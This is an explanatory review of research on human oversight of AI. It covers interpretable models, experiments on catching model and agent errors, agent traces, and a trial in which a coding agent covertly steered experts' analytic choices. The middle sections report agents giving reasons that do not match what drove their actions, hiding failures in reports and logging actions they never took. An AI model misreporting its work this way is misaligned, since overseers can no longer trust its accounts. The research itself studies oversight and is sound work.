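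Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a photograph with examples it learned in training. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, it matches the bird's head and throat to those of known sparrows and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. People can see which parts the network matched, but they can't follow how it calculated the similarity.

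Some people respond that humans can't explain how they recognise a handwritten 2 either, a point Geoffrey Hinton made in a 2018 video. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, Jessica Hullman quotes a colleague who replies that a model, unlike a brain, is an abstraction people create, and they can choose one they understand. The colleague concedes that simple models are still less accurate in some areas. Language is the clearest example today. Nobody has built a readable model that answers questions or writes computer code nearly as well as large language models do, so Rudin's proposed law would not rule those models out.

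A surrogate may be better than nothing where there is no good transparent model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false, and that people rely on experts whose stated reasons don't match how they reached their judgments. The paper cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. Those people understood the model better, but as in the apartment-price experiments, this may not help people correct the model's mistakes.

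### The asthma rule

Transparency is more useful to people who check a model before anyone uses it. They can look for a pattern that would harm a whole group of patients and correct it for everyone in the group at once.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 86% on one data set, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But another method, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others.

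Asthma patients really did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

Standard accuracy tests would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A model that learned the pattern would even have scored better. A doctor who saw only one patient's low risk score might have missed the danger too. But anyone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could see that the written rule was wrong.

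The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive care. They decided to use only models they could read, such as logistic regression, even though these were less accurate.

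One model's readable rules exposed a problem that probably affected another model trained on similar data. A developer who plans to use a black box can look for such problems deliberately by fitting a transparent model to the real outcomes and checking it for suspicious patterns. This can reveal problems in the data, but not errors that only the black box makes.

Twenty years later, Caruana's team trained an additive model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. It had an AUC of 85.8%, compared with 84.6% for a random forest. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients got earlier or more aggressive care too.

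An expert can delete the asthma term from such a model or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Choosing the new value takes medical judgment, because the data contain little information about how asthma patients fare without intensive care. Whether the term needs changing depends on the model's purpose. In slides from a 2022 talk, Caruana notes that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care.

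The asthma case shows that people can find a dangerous fault by reading a model, but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many other faults the reviewers missed. The reviewers also had medical knowledge, and by 2015 they knew about the asthma problem.

### Six planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted problems so that they could count how many of them people found. They asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six participants had an additive model and charts of its curves. The other five had a black-box model and charts from SHAP, a popular tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

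| Planted problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages had the average, 38, filled in | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs recorded the same facts about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

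Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Ten noticed that the data were old, but the researchers had asked them directly whether the model would still work today. The last four problems in the table involved how the data were recorded, and participants caught them only 11 out of 44 possible times.

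The filled-in ages all belonged to high earners, so the predictions jumped at age 38. One participant with the additive model saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart showed the problem plainly, but the participant treated it as a finding about income.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but were about as willing to put it into use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model ready for use.

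The transparent model did have some advantages. People read its charts more accurately than SHAP's, and had less confidence in the model when the names were wrong. But the two tools drew their charts differently, which may explain part of the difference. Everyone had one of the tools, so the study can't show whether people would have found fewer problems without one.

### Cues nobody was looking for

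Models can also learn shortcuts, such as recognising which hospital took an X-ray instead of detecting disease. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to depend on irrelevant cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people to assess models that identified dog breeds, and warned some participants that a model might depend on such a cue. About half of the 200 had trained a model themselves. The table shows participants' median ratings of whether they would recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

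| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were a little more doubtful about the faulty model, but on average they didn't reject it. Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected it on average. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a feature that someone has named, such as stripes, so they can reveal a cue only if someone thinks to test for it.

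Highlighted pixels also caused false alarms. In separate tests on X-rays, they often marked the hospital tag even when the model did not use it.

Some shortcuts are easier to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that was 94% accurate at telling messages about atheism from those about Christianity. The words that mattered most included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. People can see without a warning that this word has nothing to do with religion, but a blurred background is much harder to identify from highlighted pixels.

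*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view, that some explanations can reveal unknown cues. Its method compares the explanations of faulty and sound models. But a hospital with only one model cannot make this comparison, and a measurable difference may still be too subtle for a person to notice.

Developers can also use a model's internal workings to predict where it will fail. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes research that does this for inputs unlike the training data, so that a system can pass those cases to another method. A doctor or judge would not need to understand the workings for this to help.

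Sometimes people can find a fault without any insight into the model. Earlier studies of the health survey that Bin Tareaf's team used had typically reported AUCs of about 89%. Before training any models, the team reviewed the 39 inputs and identified two that people often get only after doctors find heart disease: a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan. Removing them lowered the AUC of all ten models by about five points. To find this fault, the team needed to know when doctors record each fact.

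Reading the additive model was more useful for a second problem, which was that the model missed more heart attacks in women than in men. With one cutoff for everyone, it identified about 75% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89% of the men. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs partly stood in for sex. The model's terms also showed how it had combined sex with age, general health and smoking. The team reduced the gap to 1.0 point by also giving women and men different baseline scores. But in a black-box model, setting separate cutoffs for women and men was enough to reduce the gap to 1.1 points.

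## Simplified accounts of what language models and agents did

A judge can recalculate a bail score in a few seconds, but she can't do that with the work of an **agent**, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching websites, running programs and editing files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce these steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. The person in charge therefore tends to read something shorter, usually also written by the AI, such as a plan, a summary or the model's stated reasons.

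A simplified account of what a language model or agent did can leave out the step that went wrong, or include a step that never happened. The overseer also has to find the mistake and correct it, which is more work than accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

### Reading an agent's trace

Most agents show a **trace**, a running record of their steps and the reasons for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies on whether people can use a trace to catch errors. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and runs code.

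In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes if they visited four times. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them then found the right answer. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was wordy, repetitive or hard to follow.

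The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were right.

| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
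|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the checklist, but each display came with different tasks, so easier tasks could explain the difference. In their comments, half of the participants defended at least one wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong price.

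The third study compared the usual trace with a new display that linked the checklist to the evidence in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. They were right 72.9% of the time with the usual trace and 77.1% with the new display. The published averages also imply how many errors they caught:

| | Usual trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
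| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people no longer rejected. People found errors faster with the new display (*g* = −0.65), but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time includes zero.

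The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own trace. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, which may be why people became more confident. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the displays, but few people would redo the task in everyday use.

### Code that passed its checks

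Programmers can read every line that a coding agent writes, so if they miss a mistake, it can't be because the code was hidden. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a **silent defect**, a mistake that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

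In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would see a balance of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error.

The researchers traced what people did in the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a recorded outcome:

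| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, for a total of 28, or 39%. Leaving those two aside, the share of errors they corrected was

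share with revealing evidence × share of those recognised × share of those fixed = 35/71 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 37%.

People produced evidence of a defect only 49% of the time. Once they had evidence, they recognised the defect about 86% of the time, and they fixed about 86% of the defects they recognised. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

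They were usually confident even when they hadn't fixed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded, compared with 5.8 on the others. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, since fixing a defect itself takes time.

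Programming skill seems to have mattered more than experience with AI agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no clear difference.

Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the other three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, though they were no more likely to do extra checks. Their checks were better targeted, and they interpreted the results better. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

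A visible failure also seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the supplied checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

### Written explanations and divided questions

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which people may find easier to check than a heatmap or a chart of feature weights. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested such explanations on visual puzzles, where people choose the missing panel of a pattern, and on logic questions from the American law-school entrance exam. Each person answered ten hard questions of one kind, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. The researchers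 counted how often people accepted the AI's right answers, and how often they rejected a wrong answer and chose the correct one instead.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Puzzles: right answers accepted | Puzzles: errors recovered | Exam: right answers accepted | Exam: errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| A probability for every option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

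People recovered from more than twice as many errors on the puzzles with probabilities as with explanations. But each group had only 20 people, and the differences in recovery across the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the gap may not be due to the format.

The exam questions gave the opposite result, and there the differences were significant. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its errors. Explanations improved both figures, as expected if people were really catching errors. People who saw these explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Explanations written by human experts helped less, and people who saw those were right 55.5% of the time.

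Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with the exam but not the shapes because people can compare a written argument directly with a written question, whereas they have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were less useful on the exam partly because the model was often very sure of its wrong answers. The two experiments used different models, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Even with the best support, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

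Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another of the team's studies, 27 people solved puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they then saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found, in an experiment with about 200 people, that explaining the AI's advice made no difference to how confident people were in their decisions.

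In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for ways to help people with hard questions on which the AI was unsure. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

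Other participants worked on questions that the AI had split into about nine parts each. The AI answered all the parts, people answered the ones it was least sure about, and the AI combined the results. This method did not produce the same imbalance between questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the AI's answers, but they write in their description of the method that people did see its proposed answers, so the explanation is doubtful.

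Splitting the question helped when the parts were independent, as in questions about a long text, where accuracy rose by 25 points. It did not help at all when people had to judge whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. The AI split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and did not include a question about whether anyone was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every part correctly without considering deception.

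Explanations that point to evidence may work better than ones that only argue for an answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about a document and draws a box around where it found the answer. Seventeen people correctly identified 88% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. If they had overridden every answer they thought was wrong, their override ratio would have been about 7.6 (91% of wrong answers divided by 12% of right ones).

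That is high enough to improve on a model that is right up to about 88% of the time, if people can replace its wrong answers with the right ones. But when the model was wrong, people found the correct answer from its explanation only 15% of the time. The study also had no group without boxes, so some of these errors may have been obvious without them.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Experts also use agents for decisions that have more than one defensible answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports a randomized trial that tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

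In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with help from Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate whether an advisory service made farms more productive, then recommend expanding or ending it. They made four decisions about the analysis, including whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option.

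Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% minus 14%). Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

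The agent's randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this comparison. If the result holds up, an expert could resist an agent's advice about the conclusion and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice led to.

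These figures measure deference. Yield per hectare and yield per dollar measure slightly different things, and a competent analyst could defend either. Because neither recommendation can be marked right or wrong, *p* and *q* can't be calculated, and there is no overreliance in the usual sense. The coin flip shows only how much the agent's preference changed people's decisions. An analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept an honest argument for a defensible option. To show that people defer to AI more than to a colleague, a trial would also need to give some analysts the same arguments from a person.

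Deference can still cause problems when many people use the same agent. If 20 teams adopt its preferred measure and reach the same conclusion, a reader may mistake their agreement for 20 independent confirmations. The participants' explanations would not have revealed the agent's shared influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

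The agent was also useful. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the trial's analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. So the same tool can reduce clear errors while taking over choices that have no single right answer.

KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data, but it is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points.

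### Stated reasons and actual causes

A language model's stated reasons are text it has generated, unlike the points in a bail score, which are both the explanation and the calculation. Writing the reasons may help the model reach its answer, but they may not mention everything that influenced it. Suppose a user says she thinks the answer is B, and the model writes a careful argument for B. The argument may be sound even if the model would have chosen C without her remark. A researcher could test whether the remark mattered by deleting it and seeing if the answer changes.

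Mitchell and colleagues report that agents can give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions, and can write reports that hide failures. They cite one study for each claim, which is enough to show that both happen but not how often. They also cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

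The Anthropic trial deliberately created a mismatch of this kind. The agent argued honestly for its options, but it favoured them because of a coin flip and a hidden instruction. A participant could have checked every argument and found it sound, yet still not known why the agent was arguing for an option instead of against it.

Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about motives. When one of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants ordered a pizza and side dishes, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, though the cart contained only two. Looking at the cart would have revealed the error, but people have no equivalent way to check why a model preferred one answer to another.

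Whether this mismatch matters depends on what the overseer is trying to find out. If she can check an argument step by step, as with the exam questions, it matters little whether the model reached its answer that way. How it actually reached the answer matters much more when she can't check the conclusion herself and has to decide whether to trust the model, or when she suspects it is hiding something.

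### Which findings from simple rules carry over

An account that makes sense can still make people too trusting. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's formula usually stayed closer to its absurd prices than people who didn't. People who read agents' traces accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. The mistakes are similar, although the formula described the model exactly and a trace may not describe exactly what the agent did.

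Overseers of language models also face the old problem of checking something that performs better than they do. On the 952 test questions in Xu and colleagues' main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from several people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best method for choosing between their answers added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. These were lay people, and experts might have done better on questions in their own field.

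People do not seem to neglect agents' advice the way they neglect simple rules. Emergency doctors hardly used the heart-disease equation once it was optional, while the analysts in Anthropic's trial followed their agent on most decisions. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but there are plausible reasons for the contrast. An equation adds to a doctor's work, whereas an agent does much of the work itself. An agent can also defend its advice when someone objects, which an equation can't do, and rejecting that advice may mean redoing part of the analysis.

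Agents' track records are also harder to measure. A court can apply the same points score to thousands of defendants and count its errors, but an agent may do a different task each time, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months. Grunde-McLaughlin's team used GPT-4o in their second study and GPT-5 in their third, and both are now well behind the best models. An overseer who doesn't know how often the current version is right can't tell how selectively to override it.

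Perhaps the greatest loss is that the overseer no longer knows what the system has left out. A judge can see what a two-item bail score leaves out, but someone reading an agent's summary sees the sources it used and not the better ones it never opened. Participants in the trace studies asked to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which other options it had. One said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

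## Conditions under which people catch more errors

Most explanations change how often people accept an AI's answers without making them much better at spotting the wrong ones. Researchers have therefore tried changing other conditions, such as what overseers know about the AI's past errors, when they see its answers, and how much work it takes to check them.

### Learning the right answer after each case

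A loan officer who learns the outcome of every loan can see how often the system is right overall and judge how far to trust it. With enough cases, she may also notice that it does badly with certain applicants, such as the self-employed. She needs to know about these specific weaknesses to choose which recommendations to override.

People need to see many cases to learn where a system makes errors. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time overall, a fifth of applicants are self-employed, and the system errs on 30% of their cases and 5% of the others. In 30 cases, a reviewer would expect about two errors among six self-employed applicants and one among the other 24. There is a 12% chance that she would see no errors among the six.

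Thirty cases is also what a typical experiment offers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team, which found no synergy on average. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases, and never told participants the right answers. Berger's team compared the results with and without feedback:

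| | Results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All studies, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. The data can't establish this, because only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none of them assigned feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. The direction of the pattern stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the differences that Vaccaro's team had recorded, but the studies may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

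In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) assigned feedback at random in two experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants predicted how likely couples who had met through speed dating were to want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the facts that most affected the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some got feedback after each couple, learning what had actually happened. The table shows how much people's average error fell when they revised.

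| Explanation | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| What matters in general | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| What mattered for this couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

People who received feedback moved significantly closer to the AI's predictions in both experiments, but their accuracy improved significantly only in the first. Explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, and feedback worked about as well with or without them. This conflicts with what Berger's team found, though people had little time to learn over ten scored couples.

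Feedback doesn't seem to have made people more selective either. Among those without explanations, revisions improved 57% of predictions whether or not people had feedback, and worsened 23% with feedback and 21% without. People with feedback made bigger revisions, which helped because the AI was better than they were on average. After following the AI hurt their accuracy, they trusted it less on the next couple of predictions, although one bad prediction is little evidence about the next.

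This kind of learning can backfire. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, which the student had originally answered correctly and very confidently, it always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer after a conversation.

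| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students with feedback learned to resist the bad assistant but also to trust the good one. The good assistant persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer, a far larger share than among students without feedback. An accurate AI will usually have a good record, so feedback could lower the share of its errors that people catch.

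The students' own knowledge seems to have helped them more with individual answers. In the first two experiments, the first four conversations were about questions they had felt confident about, and the last was about one they had been unsure of. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first conversation, they switched 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong, an override ratio of about 2.7. In the last conversation, students with feedback switched 76% of the time when the assistant was right and 82% when it was wrong. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

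### Telling people where the AI is weak

A developer who already knows a system's weak spots can tell the overseer about them, so that she doesn't have to find them herself. This could help even if she gets no better at judging individual cases. Take the bail judge from earlier, who overrides 5% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and a model that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Suppose 60 of its 100 errors concern a group of 200 defendants:

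| | Model's accuracy | Override ratio needed | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 in the weak group | 70% | 2.3 | 18 | 7 |
| The other 800 | 95% | 19 | 12 | 38 |

Her ratio of six is high enough for the weak group but much too low for everyone else. Reviewing every case lowers accuracy to 88.5%, but reviewing only the weak group would raise it to 91.1%. She would then correct 18 errors instead of 30 but introduce only seven.

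Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in a dynamic control task, though the improvement may have come partly from people accepting more of the AI's right answers. Berger and colleagues cite that study when they argue that guidance is most useful where people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. Warnings have also helped in other experiments, such as the one with the red message about odd apartments, but developers can warn people only about weaknesses that somebody has found.

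A system could also flag its own doubtful cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. Seeing that the assessments agreed made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing that they conflicted made no difference.

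The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so participants weren't wrong to ignore conflicts between them. Their mistake was to treat agreement as proof that the AI was right. In a system where conflict does predict errors, people might learn to use it, but this experiment can't show whether they would. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

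### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who sees the AI's answer first may start from it and look for reasons to agree. If she has to commit to her own answer first, she will at least notice when the two differ. Requiring her to do so is one kind of **cognitive forcing**, a family of techniques that make people stop and think before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these techniques to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

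*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such techniques with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. The others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

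| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people corrected more than three times as many of the AI's errors, though still far fewer than they would have avoided without the AI. But overall accuracy barely changed, so they must also have rejected more of the AI's right answers. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The override ratio rose from roughly 1.3 to 1.6, still below the ratio of three required for a model that is right 75% of the time.

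The experiment is only indirect evidence for judging first, because the main results pool the three techniques, which did not differ significantly from each other. Judging first may also not help everyone equally. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't all became much better at finding the right ingredient, but only the first group became significantly better at finding both the ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong.

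*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which asking people to judge each case before seeing the AI's answer showed no benefit on its own. The participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

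Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The others classified each sound, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. The AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases and there were only two options, so accuracy in those cases is also the share of the AI's errors that people caught. That share was 52% for those who judged first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The published spread of scores suggests that this gap could be due to chance, but it does not support judging first.

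The physicians who judged first had the skill to catch the errors. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, and from the second block on were more accurate than their final answers, so they were changing right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led them to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

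The sudden collapse to zero accuracy is unrealistic, and the physicians knew nothing about the patients beyond age group, sex and where on the body the recording came from. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a similar result in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which none of three forcing techniques reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

### Checks that take less work than the task

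People may accept wrong answers because checking isn't worth the trouble. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*, a check finds an error with probability *d* if there is one, and each error found saves *L* minutes of later work. A check that takes *c* minutes is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − *a*) · *d* · *L* > *c*.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error would take 20 minutes to repair, then checking saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes. It is sensible to skip a check that takes five minutes, but the check becomes worthwhile if a good explanation cuts it to one minute. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the check has to take less than ten seconds. More harmful errors justify longer checks, but the overseer may not be the person they harm.

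Explanations could help in some experiments and not in others because only some of them make an AI's answer easier to check. Finding a route through a maze may take minutes, but once the route is marked, anyone can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. A chart of what made an AI reject a loan doesn't make the decision easier to check in this way, because the loan officer still has to work out whether the applicant will repay.

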